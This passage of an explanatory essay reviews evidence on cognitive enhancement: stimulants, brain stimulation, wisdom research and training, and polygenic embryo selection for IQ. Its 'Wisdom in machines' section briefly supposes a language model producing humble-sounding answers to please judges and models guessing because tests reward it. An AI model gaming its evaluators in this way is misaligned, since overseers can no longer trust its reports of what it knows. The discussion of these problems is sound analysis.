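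Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of effort by the average value gained per move, which fell on all three drugs. This is limited evidence of poorer effort, because anyone who makes more moves and ends up with much the same knapsack will gain less per move. The first full knapsack each person put together is better evidence because it came before the extra moves. On the drugs, it shared fewer items with the best solution. The volunteers seem to have begun less systematically and then tried harder to make up for it.

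People who gained more than average per move on the placebo also tended to gain less than average on each drug, while those who gained less than average on the placebo tended to improve. This fits the idea that some people already have about the right level of dopamine, though the experiment did not measure dopamine. The experiment had 40 volunteers and no hypotheses stated in advance, so the reversal needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The volunteers had also never taken such drugs before, so the results may not apply to a regular user on a lower dose. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the hope that stimulants make healthy people better at difficult thinking.

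### Electric currents

In transcranial direct-current stimulation, a steady current of 1 or 2 milliamps flows between electrodes on the scalp. Much of the current stays in the scalp, and what reaches the brain is too weak to make a neuron fire. It slightly changes the voltage across neurons' membranes, so neurons under the positive electrode usually fire a little more readily and those under the negative electrode a little less.

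Reviewers disagree about whether electrical brain stimulation improves healthy people's thinking. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions and found no reliable effect on any of the mental abilities they examined. Critics objected that they had divided the studies into so many small groups that they could have missed real effects. Amy Price and colleagues reanalysed the language studies and did find an improvement. A later meta-analysis of stimulation over the front of the brain found that healthy people responded slightly faster but no more accurately. Such disputes are hard to settle because laboratories place the electrodes differently, use different currents and test different skills. Even a reliable effect from one session would only be a short-lived improvement on one task.

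Brain stimulation may also impair one ability while improving another. In a 2013 experiment, Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh taught people a set of invented number symbols over six days. Stimulation towards the back of the brain helped them learn the symbols but made it harder for them to use that knowledge automatically. Stimulation of the front of the brain had the opposite effects.

Random-noise stimulation uses a current that alternates rapidly and irregularly. One proposed explanation for its effects is stochastic resonance, in which noise makes a weak signal easier to detect. If a neuron needs 10 units of input to fire and the signal supplies only 9, it doesn't fire. Adding noise that varies between −2 and +2 units will sometimes raise the total enough to make it fire. The noise doesn't help if the signal already supplies 12 units, because the neuron fires anyway.

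Popescu, Krause and colleagues tested transcranial random noise stimulation over five days of arithmetic practice (*Transcranial random noise stimulation mitigates increased difficulty in an arithmetic learning task*, 2016). Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues used a similar course with 72 adults aged 18 to 30 (*Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation*, 2025). They divided the participants into three groups of 24. One group received stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (an area at the front of the brain involved in planning and working memory), another received stimulation of an area further back, and the third received a sham treatment. For 30 minutes a day, all three groups learned to solve some new problems with a formula and memorised the answers to others.

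Stimulation at the front of the brain made people faster at the calculations but had no reliable effect on the memorised problems. Stimulation further back had no reliable effect on either. Assuming the researchers' statistical model numbers the five days 1 to 5, it implies that the frontal group was about 0.45 seconds faster than the sham group on the first day, when the sham group took about 2.9 seconds, and about 0.12 seconds faster on the last. This narrowing was not quite statistically significant, but it raises the possibility that stimulation helped people calculate faster without helping them learn more.

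Stimulation mainly helped people whose brain scans beforehand had shown weaker coordination between the front and back areas, which was linked to slower learning in the sham group. Zacharopoulos and colleagues also found signs that stimulation could harm people whose coordination increased during the week. They found no evidence that stimulation improved working memory or executive function, and they did not test how long the advantage lasted. The result cannot be converted into IQ points, because nobody knows how speed at these invented problems relates to general ability. If a larger trial confirmed the result, it would be a reason to try the method with people who struggle with mathematics. Implanted electrodes can reach deeper areas and target them more precisely, but they raise separate questions.

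### Rested, tired and unwell

A treatment can improve someone's performance without raising it above what they could already manage on a good day. Suppose a sleepless night lowers a person's IQ score by 10 points and a drug restores 7. A trial comparing tired people on the drug with tired people on a placebo will show a gain of 7 points, even though everyone in it would have done better after a night's sleep. Modafinil's reputation seems to rest partly on trials of this kind. A 2010 review that Roberts and colleagues describe found that the drug improved only attention in rested people, but had larger effects on wakefulness, memory and executive function in sleep-deprived people. Those effects might matter more to a surgeon or a pilot at the end of a night shift than any effect on a rested brain.

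Similarly, methylphenidate can help someone with ADHD concentrate for long enough to use abilities they already have. Doing better at school as a result is a real gain, but it doesn't show what the drug would do for a classmate without ADHD. The ACTIVE trial's result, if it holds up, is also about keeping an ability that people would otherwise lose with age.

A better standard for enhancement is whether someone who is healthy, rested and used to the test can exceed their previous best. Methylphenidate has the strongest case by that standard of the methods considered here, with modest gains in recall and attention. But Roberts and colleagues could pool only the effects of a single dose, which last for hours. It is uncertain whether the gains would persist over months of daily use, since the brain adapts to many drugs. People who take stimulants for years also risk heart problems and dependence.

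## Can people be made wiser?

Drugs and training exercises add little to an adult's general ability, but people might want to improve other mental qualities besides intelligence. Someone with a very high IQ can still ruin a marriage or a company through bad judgement. Psychologists have tested a few ways of teaching better judgement, some of which take only an hour or a few minutes a day. People improve, though usually only a little, and no one has followed them for long. The results also depend on what counts as wisdom, which is much harder to test than intelligence.

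### Defining wisdom

Most psychologists, unlike the strict Stoics, treat wisdom as a matter of degree. They began to study it seriously only in the 1980s. *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2022) found fewer than ten journal articles per decade on the subject before then.

The best-known approach to wisdom comes from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. *Wisdom* (Baltes and Staudinger, 2000) defines wisdom as expertise in the conduct and meaning of life. The Berlin test has five criteria. A wise person knows a lot about human nature, has good strategies for giving advice or handling conflict, sees a problem in the context of someone's whole life, accepts that other people have different values, and can cope with uncertainty.

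The American psychologist Robert Sternberg put more weight on what people use their knowledge for. In his balance theory, wisdom means using practical know-how for the common good. A wise person balances their own interests against those of others and of society, in both the short and long term. They also judge when to adapt to their circumstances, when to change them and when to leave. By this definition, a brilliant adviser who helps a tyrant stay in power is not wise. The Berlin criteria don't exclude this adviser as clearly, and Baltes and Staudinger considered adding good intentions as a separate criterion.

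In 2020 the psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues surveyed wisdom researchers and drew up a common model. It combines moral aims, such as concern for the common good, with sound metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) finds the same few metacognitive skills in most theories of wisdom: knowing the limits of one's knowledge, paying attention to context, and weighing other people's viewpoints and interests.

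### Scoring an answer

In the Berlin test, people think aloud about a stranger's problem, such as what a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away should consider and do. In Baltes and Staudinger's example of a poor answer, the speaker calls the marriage "utterly wrong" and the whole idea crazy. In their example of a good answer, the speaker agrees that marriage at 15 is usually a bad idea but thinks of exceptions. The girl might be terminally ill, have just lost her parents, or live in another culture or period. The speaker also considers her feelings and how best to talk to her.

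Trained judges read a transcript and rate the answer from 1 to 7 on each of the five criteria. Baltes and Staudinger generally call an answer wise only if it scores above 5 on all of them. An answer with four 7s and a 4 would not qualify, even though its average is 6.4.

Scores on the Berlin wisdom test are fairly stable. When adults took the test again a year later, the correlations between their two scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.94. The test also seems to pick out people whom others consider wise. A panel of non-psychologists chose 21 people as wise from 156 candidates, without using the Berlin definition of wisdom, and those 21 did at least as well on the test as a group of clinical psychologists.

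But people score higher on the test if they think of exceptions aloud. "Don't do it" would be good advice to almost any 15-year-old, and someone who said only that to a researcher might handle the real conversation very kindly. Baltes and Staudinger acknowledge that they had little evidence on whether high scorers manage their own lives better.

Other researchers use questionnaires in which people rate themselves. This is quicker, but knowing one's limits is part of wisdom, so a wise person may give themselves a lower rating than a fool would.

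### Age and intelligence

People do not seem to grow wiser just by getting older. Baltes and Staudinger combined four studies of 533 people aged 20 to 89 and found no overall rise or fall in Berlin scores between about 25 and 75. Scores seemed to decline after that. A separate study of adolescents suggested that most of the growth happens between 15 and 25. These studies compared people of different ages, so differences between generations could have hidden some change. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* reports that middle-aged people score highest on one questionnaire, the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, and suggests that measures disagree about age because they cover different components of wisdom.

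The relationship with intelligence also varies. *How to measure wisdom* reports how four measures correlate with two kinds of mental test:

| Wisdom measure | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin test | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | −0.15 | 0.18 |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | −0.02 | 0.12 |

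An earlier Berlin study found a stronger link between intelligence and wisdom. Baltes and Staudinger report that measures of intelligence, personality and thinking style together predicted 40 per cent of the variance in wisdom scores. Intelligence uniquely accounted for only 2 per cent, but that excludes the variance it predicted jointly with the other measures. All three groups of measures shared another 9 per cent, and pairs of them shared about 12 per cent. Intelligence could therefore account for 11 to 23 per cent in total, equivalent to a correlation of 0.33 to 0.48.

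These figures allow a rough test of the claim that greater intelligence would bring wisdom with it. Suppose the whole correlation $r$ is causal and the relationship stays the same at higher levels. The expected gain in wisdom, in standard deviations, is then

$$\Delta W = r \times \frac{\Delta \text{IQ}}{15}$$

A gain of 30 IQ points would raise wisdom by 0.2 standard deviations if the correlation $r$ is 0.10, and by nearly 1 if it is 0.48. In another Berlin experiment, people discussed the problem with someone close to them, or imagined doing so, and then had time to reflect before answering. Their scores rose by nearly one standard deviation. On this test, a conversation and some time to think may therefore help about as much as 30 IQ points would on the highest estimate. The effect applied only to the problem at hand, but people can repeat the method whenever they face a difficult decision.

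### Intelligent people's mistakes

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has spent much of his career studying errors that IQ tests miss. He uses the word "dysrationalia" for a failure to think and act rationally despite adequate intelligence. One of his examples is a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

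More than 80 per cent of people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. The correct answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is not. If she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Stanovich found that more intelligent people do better when someone tells them to work through both possibilities, but have much less of an advantage when they must think of doing so themselves. On an IQ test, people get a clear problem and instructions to try their best, while in ordinary life they first have to notice that there is a problem.

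Intelligence offers even less protection against myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it suits one's own side. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Stanovich and Richard West told American students about a car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in other vehicles. When the car was German, 78 per cent thought the United States should ban it, but when it was an American Ford, only 51 per cent thought Germany should. Students with higher scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, were just as biased. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that people with greater cognitive ability were, if anything, more likely to think they were less biased than others.

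Intelligence helps with many other kinds of reasoning. In *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak present a broad test of rational thinking that covers probability, scientific reasoning and resistance to several biases. Total scores correlate with cognitive ability at about 0.7, so a large gain in intelligence would probably reduce a person's errors overall. But someone who became better at statistics without becoming fairer to opposing views could use the skill to find better arguments for what they already believed.

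### Writing about oneself from a distance

People often give friends better advice than they give themselves, which suggests that they might reason more wisely if they viewed their own problems as an outsider would. *Training for Wisdom* (Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues, 2021) tested a simple way to do this, keeping a diary in the third person.

In the first experiment, 149 people in Canada, mostly students, kept a diary for four weeks. They were meant to describe one social event at the end of each day, preferably an unpleasant one. The researchers randomly assigned about half to write about themselves by name ("Chris thinks") and the rest to write "I think". Participants averaged only about nine entries each, partly because some days had no suitable event.

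Everyone wrote about a recent conflict or irritating encounter a week before the diary began and again a week after it ended. Two raters who did not know each writer's group scored these accounts on five themes: admitting the limits of one's knowledge, recognising that circumstances change, considering other people's perspectives, looking for a compromise, and looking for a way to resolve the conflict. A score of 1 meant the theme was absent, and a 5 meant the writer raised it several times and explored it in depth at least twice.

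Scores in the third-person group rose by 0.13 points, compared with 0.02 in the other group. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference between the groups' final scores was not. The main result therefore depends partly on the third-person group's slightly lower starting scores.

The second experiment was larger and gave a clearer result. In it, 406 Americans and Canadians kept the diary for only a week and took the final test a day later. Scores rose by 0.31 points among those writing in the third person, 0.16 among those writing in the first person and 0.13 among those given no instructions about pronouns. This time the third-person group's gain was significantly larger than the others'. But the other groups still gained about half as much, perhaps because keeping any diary helps, or because everyone was taking the test for a second time.

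Grossmann and colleagues describe the effects as small to moderate and say they need independent replication. The first experiment's result held after controlling for fluid intelligence, which suggests that people can learn to reason more wisely without becoming more intelligent. But the raters judged what people wrote, not their behaviour in later arguments. Neither experiment tested wise reasoning more than a week after the diary ended. In a survey a month after the diary, however, the third-person writers in the first experiment reported feeling warmer towards people close to them when they disagreed.

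### Treating the components and correcting biases

Ellen Lee and her colleagues pooled randomised trials in *Outcomes of Randomized Clinical Trials of Interventions to Enhance Social, Emotional, and Spiritual Components of Wisdom* (2020). They found 57 trials with about 7,100 participants, and just under half of the trials reported a significant improvement. The average gain was 0.43 standard deviations for helping and caring about others, 0.67 for managing emotions and 1.00 for spirituality.

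These gains are much larger than those from brain training, but they are not gains in wisdom as a whole. The largest was in spirituality, which is not among the Berlin criteria. Many participants had a physical or mental illness, so some of the benefit may have come from relieving distress. Lee and her colleagues also found signs that researchers had published favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones in two of the three areas. The averages don't show how long any improvement lasted.

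*Debiasing Decisions* (2015), by Carey Morewedge and his colleagues, describes two experiments aimed at correcting specific errors in thinking. Participants either watched a video about biases or played a computer game in which they made judgements while investigating a mystery. The game gave players personal feedback on their mistakes and a chance to practise. Together, the experiments covered six biases, including confirmation bias, the habit of looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already thinks.

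A single session with the game reduced each bias by at least 32 per cent immediately, and two months or more later each was still at least 24 per cent below its starting level. The videos had a smaller immediate effect, at least 19 per cent, which lasted about as long. People also improved on types of problem that the training had not covered. These results are better than those of most brain training, although participants still had most of the bias they began with.

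In a later study, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether the training worked when nothing reminded people of it. The 290 graduate students in the study decided whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure, a case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Students who had already played the game were less likely to choose the inferior option supported by one-sided evidence. The case was a classroom exercise, and the study doesn't show that the training would change decisions years later.

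### Knowledge without wisdom

The British philosopher Nicholas Maxwell thinks the lack of wisdom is a problem for whole societies. In *From Knowledge to Wisdom* (1984), he argues that science and technology have enormously increased people's power to act without making them any better at deciding what to do. He counts modern war and environmental damage among the results. He blames universities for treating the growth of knowledge as their main task and hoping that benefits will follow. He wants them to begin with the problems people face in their lives, and to propose and criticise possible solutions as rigorously as scientists test theories.

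Maxwell is right that more knowledge makes foolish decisions more dangerous. A ruler with nuclear weapons can do far more harm than an equally reckless one with cavalry. But this doesn't show that universities caused the problem, or that reorganising them would solve it. No one has wisdom scores from earlier centuries, so we cannot tell whether wisdom has stood still or grown more slowly than knowledge. Governments have sometimes used new knowledge well. After chemists discovered that certain gases were damaging the ozone layer, countries agreed in 1987 to phase them out. Maxwell's argument is still a reason to think that raising intelligence alone could be risky, since it would speed up discovery without necessarily improving judgement.

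### Wisdom in machines

Johnson and colleagues similarly complain that AI has become smarter without becoming correspondingly wiser. In Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom* (2026), Johnson compares AI to a child genius who still needs guidance from human parents.

They argue that people need wisdom for problems whose solutions nobody could calculate, because the values at stake have no common measure, the situation is entirely new, or nobody can list the possible outcomes. People then rely on rules of thumb, stories and expert methods, which often conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice on different occasions. Metacognition helps a person gather the right information, choose between conflicting strategies and check that the result makes sense. For example, a leading cardiologist may realise that a junior colleague knows more about a particular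 patient, and follow the colleague's advice.

Johnson and colleagues think current AI systems are weak at this but have some ability. On easier mathematical problems, language models can judge whether a step was in the right direction, and asking a model "could you be wrong?" can prompt it to consider errors and biases. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), they propose testing AI systems on new dilemmas like those psychologists give people, with humans scoring the reasoning. They also suggest training a model to recognise when a situation calls for humility and to act accordingly. But a model could learn to produce humble-sounding answers because the judges like them. The Berlin test has the same weakness, and a language model was trained on a great deal of thoughtful advice that it can imitate.

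Johnson and colleagues hope that wiser machines would also be safer, partly because people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good. This link may not hold for machines, which could learn to reason wisely without the compassion or concern for reputation that may accompany such reasoning in people. A system with harmful aims might even pursue them more effectively if it could accurately judge the limits of its knowledge.

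Knowing the limits of one's knowledge is the easiest part of wisdom to test in a machine. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and his colleagues argue that models invent answers partly because most tests reward guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess can only help. They suggest giving one point for a correct answer and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong one, where $t$ is a chosen level of confidence. A model that has a probability $p$ of being right can then expect to score

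$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

by answering, which is more than zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. If $t$ is 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure.

OpenAI illustrated the problem by comparing two of its smaller models on a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined 52 per cent. The older model scores higher if only correct answers count, but if each wrong answer subtracts a point, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4.

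*AbstentionBench* (2025), by Polina Kirichenko and her colleagues, tested 20 models on questions that had no answer, rested on a false premise or left out necessary information. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24 per cent worse, on average, at recognising that they should not answer. As with Stanovich's students, skill at solving problems did not make the models better at noticing when something was wrong with the question. More capable models released since then may do better.

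## How much can choosing among embryos raise intelligence?

Parents who have several embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can pay a company to predict each one's IQ, then choose the embryo with the highest prediction. If the companies' own accuracy figures are right, choosing the highest-ranked of ten embryos should give an average gain of about 7 IQ points over picking one at random. But a typical round of IVF produces about five embryos, and some never lead to a birth, so a gain of 2 or 3 points is more realistic.

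### From eggs to scores

In IVF, a woman takes hormones that make several eggs mature at once. Doctors collect the eggs, fertilise them in a laboratory and grow the embryos for five or six days. They can then remove a few cells from each embryo for a DNA test, freeze the embryos and later transfer one to the womb. Since the 1990s, clinics have used such tests to avoid diseases caused by a single gene, such as cystic fibrosis. Intelligence is much harder to predict because thousands of genetic variants affect it, nearly all of them very slightly.

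A polygenic score adds these small effects together. Researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how much each variant raises or lowers the average result. The score is then

$$S = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the number of copies of variant $i$ (0, 1 or 2) and $\beta_i$ is the estimated effect of one copy. Suppose there were only two variants, one worth +0.2 points a copy and the other −0.1. An embryo with two copies of the first and one of the second would score 0.3. The intelligence model sold by Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, draws on about seven million variants, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026).

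### Why siblings are the right comparison

A score can predict well among strangers for reasons that don't help parents choose an embryo. If a variant is common in a region with good schools, people who carry it will do better on tests, and the score will include the schools' effect as if it were the variant's. Parents with certain variants may read more to their children, which helps even the children who did not inherit those variants. Embryos from one couple would all grow up with the same parents, so these influences don't distinguish between them. Comparing siblings removes most of the problem, because siblings inherit their parents' variants at random.

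Polygenic scores can be much less accurate among siblings than among unrelated people. Emily Merchant told UC Davis that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15 per cent of the variance among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5 per cent among siblings.

Siblings also differ less from each other than strangers do. If people pair at random, half the variance in a polygenic score lies between families and half within them. The standard deviation among one couple's embryos is therefore √½, or about 0.707, times that of the population. The geneticist Sasha Gusev points out in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, published in The Infinitesimal, that embryos may vary even less if people choose partners with abilities like their own.

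### The expected gain

The average benefit of choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ embryos over a random one is

$$\text{expected gain} = 15 \times r \times 0.707 \times E_n$$

In the formula for the gain in IQ points, $r$ is the score's direct effect, the number of standard deviations by which ability rises when a child's own score rises by one standard deviation. $E_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

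The best current estimates put $r$ at about 0.45. Multiplying the first three terms then gives 4.8 points, the standard deviation of predicted IQ among a couple's embryos. Choosing the best of 5 embryos should add about 5.6 points, the best of 10 about 7.3, and the best of 100 about 12. Each extra embryo adds less than the last because it is less likely to have the highest predicted IQ. A couple would need more than three billion embryos for an expected gain of 30 points.

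These are averages, and individual children will vary widely around them. If siblings' abilities correlate at about 0.5, nearly one in four children chosen from ten embryos would still have lower ability than the average expected from their parents' embryos. The score captures only part of the genetic difference between siblings, and experience and chance events in development also affect ability.

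### Embryos that do not lead to a birth

The formula assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a child, but many transfers fail. Suppose a clinic transfers embryos one at a time, starting with the highest score, until one leads to a birth. If the score has nothing to do with an embryo's chance of survival, the child will come from the best-scoring embryo among those capable of surviving. With five embryos, of which two are capable, the parents are in effect choosing from two, though nobody knows in advance which two. Averaging over all the possible numbers of survivors, and counting only couples who have a child, gives these gains for $r = 0.45$:

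| Embryos | If every embryo could lead to a birth | If half could | If a third could |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 points | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5.6 points | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 7.3 points | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 12.0 points | 10.7 | 9.9 |

Losses matter most to people with few embryos. Many IVF cycles produce too few embryos for ranking to make much difference, according to *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), an opinion from the ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine. Some patients have only one embryo with normal chromosomes, so they have no choice to make. More rounds of IVF could produce more embryos, but each round adds expense and medical risk.

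Parents may also want to select for traits other than intelligence. MeteoWeb reports that Nucleus sells 35 predictive models, covering diseases such as schizophrenia as well as height and eye colour. Parents who give equal weight to $k$ unrelated scores can expect only $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the gain on each that they would get by selecting for it alone. If intelligence is one of four, the expected gain from ten embryos falls from 7.3 points to about 3.7, before allowing for failed transfers.

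### Why the published figures differ

Published estimates of the gain from choosing among ten embryos range from about 3 to 9 IQ points. Most of the variation comes from assumptions about how accurately intelligence can be predicted from an embryo's DNA.

In 2019, Ehud Karavani and his colleagues made one of the lowest estimates. Freedom Bunker reports their result as about 2.5 points from five embryos and 3 from ten. The formula gives roughly those figures if $r$ is 0.19, meaning the score explained less than 4 per cent of the variance. Gwern, an independent researcher, also got about 3 points from ten embryos using the best score of 2016.

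Gusev estimated the gain from a much better score. A large study of siblings had estimated that common variants explain 14 per cent of the variance in IQ within families, and he treated this as the most any such score could capture. He simulated 100,000 families and found that choosing among ten embryos would raise IQ by about 6 points. Gwern used an estimate of 33 per cent, based mainly on unrelated people, and put the limit at 9 points.

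Herasight, another company that scores embryos, published a test of its own predictor in 2026. Its researchers used 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, which holds the DNA and health records of about half a million British volunteers, and left these siblings out of the data used to build the score. The direct effect was 0.355 on the Biobank's reasoning test, or 0.456 after a correction for the test's unreliability. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* had earlier put the gain from Herasight's predictor at 6 to 9 IQ points. At the corrected accuracy, the formula gives a gain of 6 points with about 6 embryos and 9 points with about 20.

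Nucleus announced a larger number in September 2026. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, said that the company's new model "can optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". The company's technical paper gives the figure as 14.3, which is the expected gap between the highest and lowest predictions among ten embryos. Parents who chose without the score would, on average, get an average embryo. Because the normal curve is symmetrical, the best embryo is only half the gap above that average, or about 7 points. Freedom Bunker reports that the technical paper also states this. Nucleus says its score explains about 19 per cent of the variance between siblings, so $r$ is √0.19, or 0.436, and the formula gives a gap of 14.2 points.

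| Estimate | Value of $r$ | Formula's gain from ten embryos | Published gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | about 0.19 (inferred from their result) | 3.1 points | about 3 |
| Herasight, uncorrected | 0.355 | 5.8 points | none |
| Gusev's ceiling | 0.37 | 6.1 points | about 6 |
| Nucleus | 0.436 | 7.1 points | about 7 |
| Herasight, corrected | 0.456 | 7.4 points | none |
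| Gwern's ceiling | 0.57 | 9.4 points | about 9 |

Even selection with a perfect genetic score would fall well short of substantial enhancement. Among the American twins and siblings in Herasight's study, genetic differences of all kinds accounted for an estimated 64 per cent of the variance in ability. A score that captured all of those effects would have an $r$ of 0.8. Choosing the highest-scoring embryo would then add about 13 IQ points with ten embryos and 21 with a hundred. A gain of 30 points would require repeated selection or the editing of many genes.

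### How accurate are the scores?

The correction for unreliability adds 1.6 points to Herasight's figure for ten embryos. The Biobank test has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so luck and distraction affect the result. This noise weakens the correlation between the polygenic score and the test, but an embryo's genes affect the child's ability, not their luck on one afternoon. The standard correction divides the observed effect by the square root of the test's reliability $\rho$:

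$$\frac{0.355}{\sqrt{0.607}} \approx 0.456$$

This correction is reasonable for estimating a gain in ability, but it doesn't make a narrow test broader. People may do well on the same test twice because they are good at that kind of question. The corrected figure therefore measures how well the polygenic score predicts a person's stable performance on verbal and numerical problems, which is only part of general ability. Herasight's researchers also studied 736 pairs of American siblings aged 9 and 10 who had taken ten different tests. The direct effect was 0.363 before correction and 0.408 after. The lower corrected figure of 0.408 would still give 6.7 points from ten embryos, so this dispute concerns a point or two.

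It also explains part of the apparent conflict with Gusev. His limit of 14 per cent is not corrected for noise in the test results. If those tests were about as reliable as the Biobank's, the corrected limit would be 23 per cent, enough for a gain of nearly 8 points from choosing among ten embryos. Some conflict remains, because Herasight's uncorrected effect corresponds to 12.6 per cent of the variance, nine tenths of Gusev's limit. Either the company has come remarkably close to a perfect score for common variants, or the sibling study's limit is too low.

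Outsiders cannot easily check the score, because Herasight has not disclosed exactly how it builds it. All three of the paper's reviewers initially asked for full details of the algorithm, but the researchers refused for commercial reasons. Two reviewers accepted this, and the third strongly recommended rejecting the paper. The journal published it with a note in which the editor wrote that nobody can independently verify how much variance the score predicts. The editor added that one of the journal's associate editors consults for Herasight but played no part in handling the paper. All the researchers work for the company and own shares in it.

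The researchers repeated their analyses with a score built from published data and say their main conclusions held. This supports the claim that scores for cognitive ability, unlike scores for education, keep most of their accuracy between siblings. The repeated analyses cannot confirm the 0.456 figure, however, because it depends on the private score. Nucleus's similar figure is some support, since the two companies are rivals and Herasight has publicly called Nucleus's predictions misleading. But both figures rely on the same short test and volunteers from the same project. The most useful check would be for an independent group to test both companies' scores on siblings whom neither company had studied.

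Even that would only test predictions about adults. Most of the Biobank's volunteers were born in the mid-twentieth century, and the same variants may have different effects on children born now. Nucleus began scoring embryos only in 2025, so any children born as a result are far too young for a meaningful IQ test.

### Ancestry and other traits

Researchers have built most scores from the DNA of people with European ancestry, and the scores predict less well for others. A score often relies on a variant that has no effect itself but tends to occur alongside one that does, and these pairings differ between populations. In Herasight's American sample, the score's effect among African American children was 66 per cent of its effect among European American children. The figure was 89 per cent for Hispanic children and 59 per cent for East Asian children, though the East Asian group had only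 136 children. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion between siblings, which the researchers did not test, an African American couple choosing among ten embryos would gain about 4.8 points instead of 7.3.

Genetic variants that affect intelligence may also affect other traits. Earlier studies found that variants associated with higher cognitive ability overlap with those associated with autism and anorexia. Herasight's researchers looked for such effects on 20 psychological traits and found mostly favourable ones, such as fewer symptoms of ADHD, with no increase in autistic traits. This is mildly reassuring, but they compared children from different families, so home circumstances could explain some of the results. The children were also 9 or 10, too young for most cases of anorexia or schizophrenia to have appeared. When the researchers compared siblings for 19 diseases, the only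 effect that passed their strictest statistical test was a lower risk of high blood pressure.

Gusev describes a stranger finding from a 2022 study, which estimated a correlation of −0.59 between variants' direct effects on a person's cognitive ability and the effects associated with the same variants in the person's parents. Taken literally, this means that variants that raise a person's own ability tend to make them a parent whose children do worse, so some of the gain from selection could disappear in the next generation. Gusev thinks it more likely that the studies have a bias nobody yet understands. Comparing siblings protects the estimate of $r$ from most such problems, but the problems are still a reason for caution about effects that no one has measured.

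### Advertising and professional advice

Nucleus advertised in the New York subway with the slogan "Have your best baby". In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's own watchdog, found that the company's marketing had overstated how accurately its screening predicts disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour (The Biotech Times, *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026). According to Freedom Bunker, the watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service can tell which embryo will be the smartest, because the company's evidence did not show that it could do so accurately.

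The watchdog's objection could be right even if selection raises intelligence on average. If siblings' abilities correlate at 0.5 and $r$ is 0.45, the higher-scoring of two embryos would become the more intelligent person about 65 per cent of the time. The top-scoring embryo of ten would become the most intelligent only about one time in four, compared with one in ten by chance.

Nucleus said it would appeal, and Freedom Bunker could find no ruling. Such appeals go to the National Advertising Review Board. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Recommends Niagen Modify or Discontinue Certain Tru Niagen* (2026) describes one over a dietary supplement. The board and the body whose decisions it reviews make recommendations and cannot ban a product.

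The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics said in 2024 that selecting embryos by polygenic risk of disease "remains unproven" (Medical Xpress, 2024). ASRM recommends that clinics not offer polygenic screening as a service. In announcing its report, ASRM said that any use should take place in research overseen by an ethics board. The society considers choosing embryos for traits such as intelligence to be outside reproductive medicine, and says that doctors should not use the tests for it. Its opinion therefore doesn't assess how well polygenic scores for IQ work. Its scientific criticisms concern disease, but several of them, such as the shortage of embryos and the bias towards European ancestry, apply equally to intelligence.

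Doctors do not have to follow this advice. A fertility specialist in Beverly Hills told CBS News that she offers Nucleus's tests as an option and that most patients who learn about them want them (*A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*). One of the clinic's patients, who said she wanted a healthy baby, paid about $10,000.

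## Could changing many genes at once go much further?

Selecting once from a realistic number of embryos would produce a gain well short of 30 points. To reach 30, a laboratory would have to select repeatedly, choose individual chromosomes, or edit many genes in the same embryo. In theory these methods could exceed 30 points, and one physicist has claimed that a gain fifty times larger is possible. No laboratory can yet carry out any of these methods in full, and the larger the projected gain, the less evidence supports it.

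### Several generations in a dish

Iterated embryo selection selects embryos over several generations without waiting for children to grow up. Carl Shulman first described it in its current form in 2009, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. A laboratory scores a batch of embryos and keeps the best. From these it takes stem cells, which can turn into any kind of cell in the body, and grows them into eggs and sperm. It combines these into new embryos and starts again. Only an embryo from the last batch goes into a womb. If each round took six months, ten rounds would take five years, compared with about 250 years for ten ordinary human generations.

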